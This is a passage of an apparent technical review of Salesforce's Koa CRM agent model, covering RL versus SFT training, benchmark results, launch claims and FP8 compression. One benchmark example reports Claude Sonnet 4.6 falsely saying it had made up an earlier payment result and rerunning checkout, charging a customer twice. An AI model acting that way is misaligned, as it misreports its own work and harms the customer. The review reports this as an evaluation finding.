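### Did RL work better than imitation?

Before settling on RL, Chen and colleagues tried SFT on the same base model. They generated practice conversations with APIGen-MT, a method one of Koa's lead authors had worked on earlier. The software kept only conversations in which the tool calls ran successfully and the agent completed the task. It then split each conversation into one example for each of the agent's decisions. If a customer asks where her order is, one example would teach the model to look up the order. The next would include the result and teach the model to report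 the delivery date.

SFT would train the model to assign a higher probability to the reference response at each step. Under RL, the model continues from the results of its own earlier choices, including mistakes that a successful example would never contain. This is a good reason to expect RL to help more in long conversations.

The table compares the results on BFCL (the public test of tool calls), Tau2Bench (the public customer-service test) and CRM Bench (Salesforce's own test of CRM work). All checkpoints ran in BF16. The RL checkpoint is the model the September report calls Koa, and it had finished only the public-data stage.

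| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 54.12% | 53.25% | 59.50% |
| BFCL, overall | 64.73% | 65.03% | 66.63% |
| Tau2Bench | 68.64% | 70.04% | 69.41% |
| CRM Bench | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The RL model has a clear lead only on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. If each of the four multi-turn categories has 200 tasks, the RL model completed 43 more than the base model, and the SFT model completed seven fewer than the base, a drop small enough to be chance. More than half of the RL model's gain over the base comes from tasks with a missing function, which Salesforce may have trained it on separately. But the RL model also beat the SFT model by three to seven points in each of the other three categories, so separate training on missing functions can't explain the whole difference between them.

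On Tau2Bench, SFT beat RL by the equivalent of fewer than two of the 278 tasks, which is too few to matter. SFT also did better on CRM Bench, the test closest to Salesforce's business. Both methods scored 0.77 on tool calls there, and SFT's advantage came mainly from its written replies (0.89 against 0.85). Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to the test consisting mostly of single exchanges, and they chose the RL checkpoint because agents need to handle longer interactions. That choice is reasonable, but it means the September version of Koa was not their best model on their own CRM test.

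Some of SFT's other gains look larger than they are. Chen and colleagues describe a jump in the model's score for recognising when a tool is relevant, from 68.75% to 87.50%. Those percentages fit a test with only 16 tasks, so the model may have got just three more right.

### Why the test says little about stronger imitation

The SFT run used a very low learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. The rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and then declined. Developers often fine-tune large models at rates 20 to 200 times higher, around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The run's optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so even a thousand steps at the peak rate would move a weight by only about 0.00005. For a weight of 0.02, a change that small disappears when the model is rounded to BF16.

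Chen and colleagues chose the low learning rate to protect the base model's existing abilities. The loss on held-back examples barely moved, which they took as an early sign that the model had little left to learn from SFT. But the loss would also barely move if the training were too weak. Testing several higher learning rates would help separate the two explanations, but the report describes only one.

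The data and tasks also differed. The SFT examples used tools from BFCL and the airline section of Tau2Bench, while the RL run used four other environments. This gave SFT the advantage of practising with some of the tests' own tools. However, the researchers dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens, which may have removed some of the long conversations where SFT turned out to be weak. Its score on BFCL's long-context tasks fell from 59.5% to 55.5%. The comparison is therefore between two complete training recipes and can't isolate the effect of RL.

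Chen and colleagues also caution that the base model had already undergone extensive RL. NVIDIA says this training drew on 37 datasets. Chen and colleagues accept that the result might change if both methods started from a model without that training, and they limit their conclusion to this base model. They suggest combining SFT and RL in future work, but warn that the two stages can interfere with each other.

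Other companies' results support RL for this kind of work without ruling out SFT. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, writing for the AI data company Scale AI, trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to answer questions about contracts by searching them in several steps. RL beat SFT by about 10 percentage points. In *Teaching NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to route code reviews*, by the code-review software company CodeRabbit, SFT raised another Nemotron model's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.4% on 1,000 test tasks. CodeRabbit had tried three learning rates and then applied GRPO, an RL method, to the resulting checkpoint. Both companies have a commercial interest in their results, and routing code reviews is much simpler than a customer conversation.

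### Was SFT part of Koa after all?

Salesforce's launch release lists SFT as part of Koa's training, which conflicts with the technical report. A later change of method can't explain this, because the September report has the same date as the release and the October report still describes RL as starting from the base model. Salesforce does not appear to have explained the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the release describes the whole project, including the preliminary SFT study. That would also explain why it lists NeMo AutoModel, Nvidia's fine-tuning software. The launch claims could instead refer to an unpublished checkpoint that was trained with SFT, since the release doesn't identify the checkpoint behind its benchmark claim.

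According to the technical report, Salesforce did not use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make the Koa checkpoints with published scores. The report is the better source for these checkpoints because it describes the training in detail and was written by the people who did the work. The model had already learned by imitation during Nvidia's post-training.

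## Does Koa match the leading models at CRM work?

The version of Koa that Salesforce now runs beat its base model on all three of the company's own CRM tests. It came close to GPT-5.5, scoring higher on one set of tasks and lower on the others. But the tests are small, and no published result shows the threefold reduction in errors that Salesforce claimed at launch.

### Two reports and two models called Koa

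The two technical reports differ in more than the checkpoint they call Koa:

| | September report | October report |
|---|---|---|
| Model called Koa | Checkpoint after the public-data stage | Checkpoint after both RL stages, compressed to FP8 |
| CRM tests | CRM Bench | CRM Bench, CRMAgentBench and a production tool-calling benchmark |
| Rival models | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
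| Koa's CRM Bench score | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The October report is a much better guide to CRM work than the September report, which does not show how Koa handled a whole CRM task because CRM Bench mostly tests single exchanges. Articles from launch week, including Goldstuck's, quote the 0.86 figure for an earlier version of Koa, which Salesforce has since trained further.

Chen and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.8 out of the October tables. Opus had scored 0.87 on CRM Bench in September, the same as the deployed Koa in October, so on that test, at least, the omission did not make Koa look better. But customers choosing between Koa and Claude have less information, because the two newer tests have no published score for Opus.

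### Whole tasks: CRMAgentBench

CRMAgentBench is the closest of the three tests to what an Agentforce agent does. It has 97 tasks in five business areas, and each task takes several exchanges. The percentages in this table are from Chen and colleagues. The task counts are inferred from the published percentages for the five areas, which fit groups of 21, 13, 23, 21 and 19 tasks. With those group sizes, each overall score corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks.

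| Model | Tasks completed | Probable count out of 97 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 88 |
| Koa, deployed checkpoint | 87% | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 80 |
| Base | 79% | 77 |

Salesforce's training appears to have raised the model from slightly below GPT-4.1 to slightly above it, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the base model and GPT-5.5. That is a useful improvement for a training run on five machines. But the gain is only about seven tasks, and Koa trails the leaders by four. In the smallest area, which has 13 tasks, one task changes the score by almost eight points.

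If the 97 tasks are a random sample of the work an agent might do, the uncertainty in Koa's lead over the base is roughly:

```
difference     = 84/97 − 77/97 = 7.2 points
standard error = √(0.866 × 0.134/97 + 0.794 × 0.206/97) = 5.4 points
95% range      = 7.2 ± 1.96 × 5.4 = about −3 to +18 points
```

The range includes zero, so this result alone can't rule out that Koa is no better than its base. The calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the two models as if they had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, so the comparison should rest on how many tasks each model completed that the other did not. If Koa completed seven tasks that the base failed, and the base completed none that Koa failed, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If those counts were 12 and five, the figure would be about 14%. Salesforce could settle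 this by publishing the results for each task.

The same caution applies to the gap between Koa and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads by four tasks out of 97, or 4.1 points, give or take about 9. It is probably the better model on this test, but Koa could easily match or beat it on another 97 tasks of the same kind.

Gemini 3.7 Flash may be the more important rival. It scored as well as GPT-5.5 and belongs to Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. Salesforce's case for Koa is partly about cost, so Koa has to compete with cheap rented models as well as the most capable ones.

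### Single tool calls: the production benchmark

The second test scores individual tool calls. A call counts as a full success only if both the function and its arguments are right, so a call to the right function with the old postcode would fail.

The benchmark has two sets of examples, one labelled by people and one synthetic. The published scores on the human-labelled set are consistent with a total of about 349 calls, a figure inferred from their decimals.

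| Model | Full success, human-labelled set | Probable count out of 349 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Koa, deployed checkpoint | 84.8% | 296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 294 |
| Base | 81.9% | 286 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 275 |

This is Koa's best result against the leading models. Koa beat GPT-5.5 by about 21 calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two, which is effectively a tie. Nvidia's base model had already beaten GPT-5.5 by 11 calls before Salesforce trained it, so roughly half of Koa's lead over GPT-5.5 came from the base model.

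On the synthetic set, GPT-5.5 leads instead, with 90.2% to Koa's 84.7%. Koa's score is almost the same on both sets, while GPT-5.5's differs by more than 11 points. The simple averages of the two sets are nearly equal, at 84.8% for Koa and 84.5% for GPT-5.5.

One possible reason is that the human and synthetic labels differ on which call is right. Suppose the shopper writes "send it to my office". One model asks her for the address, and another looks for an office address in her account. Both are sensible, but a label usually accepts only one. If Salesforce's labellers chose the first and the synthetic labels were based on the second, each model could do well on one set and badly on the other. Koa may have learned some of the company's conventions from its training tasks, but that can't fully explain the results, because the base model had no such training and still beat GPT-5.5 on the human-labelled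 set.

The human labels should probably get more weight, because people who know the product can judge better than a program what an agent should have done, and because the conventions of Salesforce's own agents matter to its customers. But a customer whose procedures differ from the labellers' could get results closer to those on the synthetic set.

### What the in-domain stage added

The in-domain stage trained Koa on tasks from Salesforce's production agent specifications, so its effect should be easiest to see in a test of production tool calls. On the human-labelled set of 349 calls, full success rose from 82.5% (288 calls) after the public-data stage to 84.2% (294 calls) after the in-domain stage, both measured before compression.

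| Step | Probable correct calls out of 349 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 286 | |
| After the public-data stage | 288 | +2 |
| After the in-domain stage | 294 | +6 |
| After compression to FP8 | 296 | +2 |

Compression isn't meant to improve a model, so the last two calls are almost certainly luck. They give some idea of how far a score can move for reasons unrelated to training, and a difference of six calls is not much larger. The stage built from Salesforce's own specifications did contribute more than the general one, as the company would hope, but this is weak evidence that an agent's specification can also serve as good training material.

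Koa's overall score on CRM Bench rose from 0.86 in the September report to 0.87 for the deployed checkpoint. Rounding could account for most of that change, because the September score works out to about 0.863 before rounding, and a score of 0.865 would round to 0.87.

The stage may also have made the model's written replies worse. The deployed model scores below the base's 0.85 for written replies on CRM Bench, according to Chen and colleagues, whereas the September checkpoint had equalled it. As the overall score still rose slightly, the model must have improved at choosing topics or calling functions. The lower reply score fits the coverage rule used in training, which gives no credit for clarity or friendliness, though a customer would notice both.

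### Single exchanges: CRM Bench

CRM Bench gives the model one request from a Salesforce or Agentforce workflow and scores up to three things. The topic score measures whether the model chose the right part of the agent, such as orders instead of refunds. The function-call score covers the tool call, and the text score covers the written reply. The September report has the fullest set of results:

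| Model | Topic | Function call | Text | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Koa, September checkpoint | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Base | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The overall score obscures differences among its three parts. Chen and colleagues call it a weighted average, but in every row it equals the plain average of those parts to two decimal places. Koa beat GPT-4.1 overall only because GPT-4.1 wrote poor replies. At calling functions, the skill Salesforce most wanted to improve, the September Koa trailed all three rented models, and GPT-4.1, the oldest of them, scored highest.

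Salesforce's training still raised the function-call score from 0.71 to 0.77, removing about a fifth of the base model's errors. Whether the rise could be luck depends on the number of questions, which can't be worked out from scores given to two decimals. Six more correct answers out of 100 would be well within chance, but the same rise over 1,000 questions would be hard to put down to luck.

The imitation-trained model from Salesforce's preliminary study scored 0.88 on this test, higher than the deployed Koa did after two stages of RL. A company that wanted an agent only for single exchanges might reasonably have chosen the imitation-trained model.

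### How certain are the differences?

The ranges below use the same method as the calculation for CRMAgentBench and the inferred counts. They are approximate, and a call-by-call comparison would probably narrow them.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| CRMAgentBench: Koa and base | +7.2 | −3 to +18 |
| CRMAgentBench: Koa and GPT-4.1 | +4.1 | −6 to +14 |
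| CRMAgentBench: Koa and GPT-5.5 | −4.1 | −13 to +5 |
| Human-labelled calls: Koa and base | +2.9 | −3 to +8 |
| Human-labelled calls: Koa and GPT-5.5 | +6.0 | 0 to +12 |
| Human-labelled calls: after and before the in-domain stage | +1.7 | −4 to +7 |

Koa's lead over GPT-5.5 on human-labelled calls is the only difference larger than its margin of error, and only barely. Koa's gain over its base model is more believable than any single row would make it, because Koa improved on all three tests, which measure different things. Salesforce very likely made the model better at CRM work, but the published figures are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a large one.

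Models also give different answers when they repeat the same task, which adds to the uncertainty. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran 16 models three times each on 555 CRM tasks. The base completed 364 tasks in the first run, 382 in the second and 375 in the third, a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. On a test with only 97 tasks, a similar model's score would typically vary by about four points between runs. If Salesforce ran CRMAgentBench once, a lucky run for Koa and an unlucky one for the base could account for much of the seven-task gap.

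### "Matches or exceeds"

Koa beat GPT-5.5 and was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the human-labelled tool calls, which supports Salesforce's launch claim about "CRM actions". But Koa trailed GPT-5.5 by four tasks on CRMAgentBench, by more than five points on synthetic tool calls and by 0.03 on CRM Bench.

The strength of the claim also depends on which benchmark Salesforce meant. The "CRM Benchmark" in the release may be CRM Bench, which has a similar name and includes topic and function-call scores that fit the release's examples. But Salesforce uses similar names for several tests. In an earlier account of its research, it describes an "agentic benchmark for CRM" meant to help businesses choose the model, or combination of models, to power their agents.

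If the release means CRM Bench, its claim does not fit the September report well. "CRM actions" would most naturally mean function calls, on which Koa scored 0.77 and the three rented models scored 0.82 to 0.85. The report's abstract is more modest than the release of the same day. Chen and colleagues write that Koa improves on its base and surpasses "a strong proprietary baseline" (GPT-4.1) but remains below the strongest frontier models. Goldstuck noticed the difference in launch week and pointed out that GPT-5.5 still led the CRM test.

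In the October results, Koa performs at about the level of the leading models on single tool calls and somewhat below them on whole tasks. This is a good result for a model with 12.7 billion active weights, and Salesforce could have presented it that way at launch.

### "3x fewer errors"

The second half of the claim is much harder to support, and Salesforce does not appear to have explained it since the launch. The simplest test is to count every failure as an error and calculate the score Koa would need for the claim to hold.

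| Test | Koa's error rate | GPT-5.5's error rate | A third of GPT-5.5's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRMAgentBench | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| Tool calls, human-labelled | 15.2% | 21.2% | 7.1% |
| Tool calls, synthetic | 15.3% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| CRM Bench, overall | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| CRM Bench, function calls (September checkpoint) | 23% | 18% | 6% |

No table in either report shows Koa making a third as many errors as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Koa made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in only one row, where it made 28% fewer. On the synthetic calls, it made over 50% more errors than GPT-5.5.

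The claim isn't true of the older models either. On CRMAgentBench, Koa failed about 13 tasks, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1 and 20 for the base model. A third of the base model's failures would be only six or seven.

One result comes close to "3x". On the text part of CRM Bench in September 2026, GPT-4.1 had an error rate of 40% and Koa 15%, a ratio of 2.7. Salesforce could have arrived at "3x" if it compared Koa with GPT-4.1 and used a later checkpoint or a slightly different version of the test. But the text part tests written replies rather than CRM actions, and GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model at the time.

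Salesforce may instead have counted only one type of error, such as malformed or repeated tool calls. Koa's training penalised both, so a threefold drop is plausible, and it would resolve the apparent contradiction in the launch sentence. That drop would be worthwhile, but a customer who read "3x fewer errors" would expect a broader improvement. Until Salesforce says what it counted, customers would do best to disregard the claim when choosing a model.

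### A larger Salesforce test that leaves Koa out

CRM-Agent-Bench appears to be a larger successor to CRMAgentBench. It came out on 22 October, 13 days after the October report on Koa, and two of its three authors, Monojit Banerjee and Zhujun Lan, had also worked on Koa. Some of its 555 tasks come from five CRM applications whose names match the five areas of CRMAgentBench. The others come from 22 families of example workflows that Salesforce publishes for Agent Script. The results cover 16 models, including the Nemotron model that Koa is built on, but not Koa itself.

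The scoring is stricter than in most tests of this kind. A model passes a task only if it meets every condition set for that task. The conditions can cover the calls the model must make, their arguments and order, what it tells the customer, how the data should look at the end and what it must not change.

In one task, a customer wanted to pay $15.50 and should have received 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the payment, sent the receipt, awarded the points and told the customer so. When the customer asked for more details, the model wrongly said that it had made up the earlier result, and then ran the whole checkout again. The customer paid twice and received 310 points. The checks on calls, order and replies all passed, and only the check on the final data caught the mistake. For the four models Banerjee and colleagues examined in this way, judging the replies alone would have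 raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

This kind of check would be especially useful for Koa, because its main scoring rule in training did not penalise unwanted changes.

The table compares the base model with some of the rented models. The cost is for one run of all 555 tasks at list prices, without discounts for reusable text.

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Passed in all three runs | Cost |
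|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 79.7% | 78.2% | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 78.4% | 73.5% | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 74.8% | $92.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 73.6% | 70.6% | $4.77 |
| Koa's base | 65.6% | 60.8% | 51.0% | $8.60 |

The base was nearly 16 points behind GPT-5.5, a wider gap than the 12 points on CRMAgentBench. Three areas of the new test (field service, sales and marketing) come entirely from the original applications, so their results can be roughly compared with those from the older test. GPT-5.5 completed 58 of their 62 tasks, or 94%, close to its 91% on CRMAgentBench. The base completed 43, or 69%, well below its earlier 79%. The reasoning settings may partly explain this. Banerjee and colleagues ran all the models with low reasoning effort, while Chen and colleagues ran Koa in its thinking mode, and a smaller model may lose more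 when it reasons less. If so, Koa's standing against GPT-5.5 could depend on how much reasoning Salesforce allows it in live use, where response time matters.

If Koa closed the same share of the gap on this test as on CRMAgentBench, it would score about 76%, roughly the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. This is only a guess, because it extrapolates from one small test to another.

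The base model's failures also suggest what Salesforce's training had to fix. It made an average of 2.1 tool calls per task, the fewest of the 16 models, and a wrong or missing action was the main cause of 157 of its 191 failures. It also had the best record of obeying prohibitions. It avoided everything forbidden in 95.2% of the tasks that had such a rule, compared with 92.1% for GPT-5.5, but it completed only 59.4% of those tasks. It most likely broke few rules because it often failed to act. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a forbidden action can be absent simply because the model did not act at all.

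Koa's training discourages that habit, because the model earns points only when it completes the customer's request. This probably explains much of why Koa does better than its base model on whole tasks. But a model that acts more often also has more chances to change the wrong record, and the published results don't show whether Koa does so.

Consistency across repeated runs would also matter to a business. The base model passed about two-thirds of the tasks in an average run but only 51% of them in all three, so a workflow that succeeds in a trial may well fail the next day. GPT-5.5 passed 74.8% of them in all three. Salesforce doesn't appear to have published a similar figure for Koa on CRM tasks.

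GPT-5.6 Luna cost little more than half as much as Koa's base model and completed 15 percentage points more of the tasks. Salesforce runs Koa on its own machines, so the base model's list price is a poor guide to what Koa costs. But a small rented model already offers most of GPT-5.5's performance at about a twentieth of its price, and Koa would have to beat that combination to save money on routine work.

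### Newer models and outside tests

Newer rival models have come out since Salesforce chose its comparisons. On CRM-Agent-Bench they are only slightly better than GPT-5.5, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the same number of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash led in all three rounds, averaging 85.5% against 82.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore still a reasonable comparison for this type of work in October. But neither the Koa report nor CRM-Agent-Bench includes GPT-6 Astra.

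Salesforce made all three CRM tests on which it has published a score for Koa, and it ran the rival models itself. Few others know as well what Agentforce agents have to do, which helps in designing relevant tests. But Salesforce also decided what counts as a correct answer, how to prompt each model and which checkpoint to report. Small choices like these can easily shift a score by the few points that separate Koa from its rivals. There is no sign that Salesforce manipulated the results, and it published several unflattering ones.

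No outside organisation appears to have published a test of Koa on CRM work. Only pilot customers can use Koa, and those quoted in the launch release gave no measurements. Chen and colleagues say CRM Bench has been released, which would let others check the rented models' scores but not Koa's. They report no Koa score on CRMArena-Pro, an older public test by Salesforce's researchers.

CRM-Agent-Bench would be the easiest way to fill the gap. Its code is public and it needs no live CRM system. Its example agent sends each message to one part of the agent with its own tools, much like the routed conversations used to train Koa. Three runs with Koa and its base model under the same settings would give a far more precise estimate of what Salesforce's training achieved, and the company could do them before Koa is generally available.

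## What happened to Koa's general abilities after training and compression?

The deployed Koa does about as well as its base model on a public customer-service test and slightly worse on a public test of tool calls. It no longer has the gain on long tool-calling tasks that Chen and colleagues stressed in September. Some of that gain disappeared in the in-domain stage, and the rest disappeared when Salesforce compressed the model.

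### Customer service in three industries

Tau2Bench simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a phone company. The model under test talks to a simulated customer and calls the company's tools. Software then compares the company's final data with the expected result and gives a pass or a fail, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* explains for the original version of the test. Chen and colleagues ran the 278 tasks four times and averaged the results.

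| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 81.6% | 95.8% | 83.99% |
| Koa, deployed checkpoint | 60.5% | 83.3% | 59.2% | 69.33% |
| Base | 61.5% | 79.9% | 60.5% | 68.64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 74.1% | 34.2% | 54.48% |

Koa's lead over its base model amounts to two tasks out of 278, so Salesforce's training made no clear difference here. Koa beat GPT-4.1 by almost 15 points, but the base model was already 14 points ahead of GPT-4.1.

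GPT-5.5's lead over Koa comes entirely from the telecom tasks. In those tasks, the simulated customer can change settings on her own phone, and the agent has to talk her through part of the repair. The simulated customers in Salesforce's training of Koa only wrote messages, so that training probably did little for this skill. Koa's size isn't the obstacle, since *Nemotron 3 Super* lists a telecom score of 95.0% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B. In *J-tau* (2026), which tests models on Japanese versions of the same tasks, two larger open-weight models scored above 96%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 64.0% on telecom in Salesforce's September tests, so a low score there doesn't mean a model is weak in general.

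Scores from different reports are hard to compare. Nvidia measured the same base model at 62.8% on retail, 17 points below Salesforce's figure, perhaps because the two companies used different prompts or simulated customers. That gap is far larger than any change Salesforce's training made to the score on this test.

The test also contains mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708, but the grader's expected answer is $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights. The simulated customers seem fairly reliable. In a related test, *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found that only four of 194 conversations contained simulated-user errors that could make the task impossible, a rate it describes as comparable to telecom's.

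### Four checkpoints on the tool-calling test

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) covers more kinds of tool use but has less to do with customer service. Some of its questions need a single tool call, and others require searching the web or remembering earlier facts. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), the multi-turn tasks typically take three to ten turns and use tools such as a simulated file system, a mock social network, a calculator and a support-ticket system. These tasks come in four versions with 200 tasks each, including the missing-function version discussed earlier.

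The October report gives results for every stage of Koa's training:

| Checkpoint | Overall | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 64.73 | 54.12 | 71.50 | 52.90 | 71.67 |
| After the public-data stage | 66.63 | 59.50 | 73.50 | 52.04 | 71.66 |
| After the in-domain stage | 64.31 | 57.50 | 67.00 | 54.62 | 62.70 |
| After compression to FP8 (deployed) | 63.87 | 53.50 | 74.50 | 50.75 | 63.79 |

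Of the 800 multi-turn tasks, the base model completed 433 and the September checkpoint 476. The count then fell to 460 after the in-domain stage and 428 after compression. The deployed Koa completed five fewer tasks than the base model, a difference that could easily be chance, but the gain of 43 that supported the September report's main conclusion is gone. A customer who read that report would expect a model better at long tool-calling tasks than the one Salesforce now runs.

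According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test, web search and memory together make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, and irrelevance detection and two kinds of single calls 10% each. These weights reproduce the published totals for all of Salesforce's trained checkpoints, but they give the base model 64.94 instead of 64.73. The deployed Koa may therefore be 1.1 points below its base, rather than the published 0.9. Worse irrelevance detection accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 points, and most of the rest comes from simple single calls.

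### Why did Koa get worse at declining to use a tool?

Irrelevance detection is the ability to recognise that none of the available tools fits a request. In an example from EvalScope, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only tool calculates body mass index, so the correct response contains no tool call. *When2Call* (2025) gives an example closer to Koa's work, in which a customer-service model with no weather tool is asked about tomorrow's weather. The model should say that it can't answer instead of inventing a tool or a forecast.

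Koa scored 63.79% on this test, down from the base model's 71.67%, so it makes a needless call on about 36 such questions in 100 instead of 28. The test has 1,124 questions, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop. In the online shop, a customer might ask about gift wrapping when the agent's only tools look up orders and change addresses. BFCL counts a needless lookup and a needless address change as the same error, though the lookup would only waste a moment and the address change could send her parcel to the wrong place.

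This could plausibly result from Salesforce's scoring rule, which gives no credit for an answer about a customer's data without a successful tool call. Attempts that call tools will usually outscore those that don't, so the model could learn to expect that some tool always fits. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in function calling generally, the measures used to train and test models influence whether they hold back from calling a tool.

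But the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four environments in the public-data stage used it, yet irrelevance detection barely changed in that stage and fell in the in-domain stage. It also fell, to 67.93%, in the model that Salesforce trained by imitation, which involves no scoring rule.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Most tasks built from an agent's specification will be possible with the agent's tools, so a model trained on them gets little practice in declining. The public-data stage's missing-function results suggest that Salesforce included practice with missing tools there, which may have offset this, but the in-domain stage may have had no such practice. Nvidia's warning about training in a single environment also supports this explanation, since the deployed Koa came from a single-environment run.

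Salesforce could test this explanation by repeating the in-domain stage with the same scoring rule but including some requests that no tool can satisfy. If irrelevance detection recovered, the original tasks would be the likely cause of the decline.

### How FP8 compression works

Reducing Koa's weights from 16 bits to 8 is a form of compression called quantization. It halves the memory for the weights it covers, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so most weights have to be rounded to the nearest one. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a common form of FP8, which uses one bit for the number's sign, four for its rough size and three for finer detail. A whole table of weights shares one scaling factor.

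The largest number this format can hold is 448. If the largest weight in a table is 0.448, the scaling factor is 0.001. The software divides each weight by that factor, rounds the result to the nearest FP8 value, and multiplies by the factor again when the model uses the weight:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.001 | Nearest FP8 value | Weight in use |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.448 | 448 | 448 | 0.448 |
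| 0.205 | 205 | 208 | 0.208 |
| 0.0337 | 33.7 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 0.0051 | 5.1 | 5 | 0.005 |

The third weight changes by about 5%. Errors like this partly cancel out over billions of weights, so a compressed model usually behaves much like the original.

The software also compresses the numbers that pass between layers. Their range depends on the text, so it isn't known in advance. Calibration estimates the range by running sample texts through the model and recording how large the numbers get. If the largest is 8.96, the scaling factor is 0.02. In live use, a value of 3.1 would then become 3.2, a small error, but a value of 12 would exceed the range, and the software would cut it to 8.96. Calibration therefore works best with text that resembles what the model will process in live use.

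Calibration needs little data. Nvidia used 256 samples from its supervised fine-tuning data to calibrate its own FP8 version of Nemotron 3 Super. It compressed the experts and the Mamba layers but kept the weights for the attention calculations in 16 bits and the router in 32 bits, because small errors in those parts can do more damage.

### What changed when Salesforce compressed Koa

Calibration chooses scaling factors and doesn't teach the model anything, so the best result one would normally expect is no change. Several of Koa's scores moved much more than that, in both directions:

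| Measure | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---:|---:|
| CRM Bench, function calls | 0.78 | 0.845 |
| CRM Bench, written replies | 0.82 | 0.782 |
| Tool-name accuracy | 0.948 | 0.966 |
| Tau2Bench | 69.70% | 69.33% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 57.50% | 53.50% |
| BFCL, web search | 67.00% | 74.50% |
| BFCL, memory | 54.62% | 50.75% |

Koa's function-call score on CRM Bench rose from 0.78 to 0.845 during compression, which accounts for almost half of its gain over its base model on this measure. The deployed model is level with GPT-4.1 and ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.82. Without the rise, Koa would have trailed both.

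Other developers have seen much smaller changes after compressing models to FP8. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares 16-bit and FP8 versions of one model on 32 tests. With FP8, 17 scores rose and 15 fell, with an average change of 0.06 points. Only three scores changed by more than two points, all on tests with at most 541 questions. The Tau2Bench score of Koa's base model fell from 61.15% to 61.07% in Nvidia's FP8 version. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a fall from 53.76% to 53.15% on BFCL for the smaller Nano model.

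Chance is probably the main reason for Koa's larger score changes. Rounding slightly alters the probability of each token, which can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. One different choice early in a long task can change everything that follows. On CRM Bench, a rise of 6.5 points could be due to chance if there were 100 function-call questions, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if there were 500. Web search scores can also change because search results vary from day to day. On Tau2Bench, Koa's total stayed steady after compression, but it gained more than five points on retail and lost at least four on both airline and telecom.

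Harsher compression can still raise a score by chance. When Nvidia compressed the successor to Koa's base model to 4 bits, one setting raised its score on a science test by half a point and lowered another score by three points, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

Calibration on business conversations could explain the fall in multi-turn scores, because it would preserve more precision on CRM work than on the file systems and social networks in BFCL. Cohere (2026), which sells AI agents to businesses, questions the usual practice of calibrating on short chats when a model has to do long tasks with many tools, although its example concerns 4-bit weights. Calibration can't explain the rises, though, because it only limits the damage from compression and can't make a model choose the right function more often than before.

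Compression may also have made Koa slightly more likely to call a tool instead of writing a reply, which could explain why its function-call score rose and its text score fell. But that change should also have worsened irrelevance detection, which improved by a point.

Nvidia found a clearer example of changed behavior in an early version of Nemotron 3 Super. Storing the Mamba layers' running summaries in 16 bits instead of 32 made answers on one coding test up to 40% longer, with almost no effect on accuracy. Each summary builds on the last, so the rounding errors add up. Nvidia fixed this by rounding up or down at random, with odds set so that the errors cancel out on average. Salesforce doesn't appear to have said which setting it used for Koa, or whether compression changed the length of the model's answers.

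The drop on multi-turn tasks is harder to dismiss than most of these changes because it was measured on 800 tasks. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a range from roughly a nine-point drop to a one-point gain, so real damage is likely but not certain without repeated runs.

### Did the calibration data include customer conversations?

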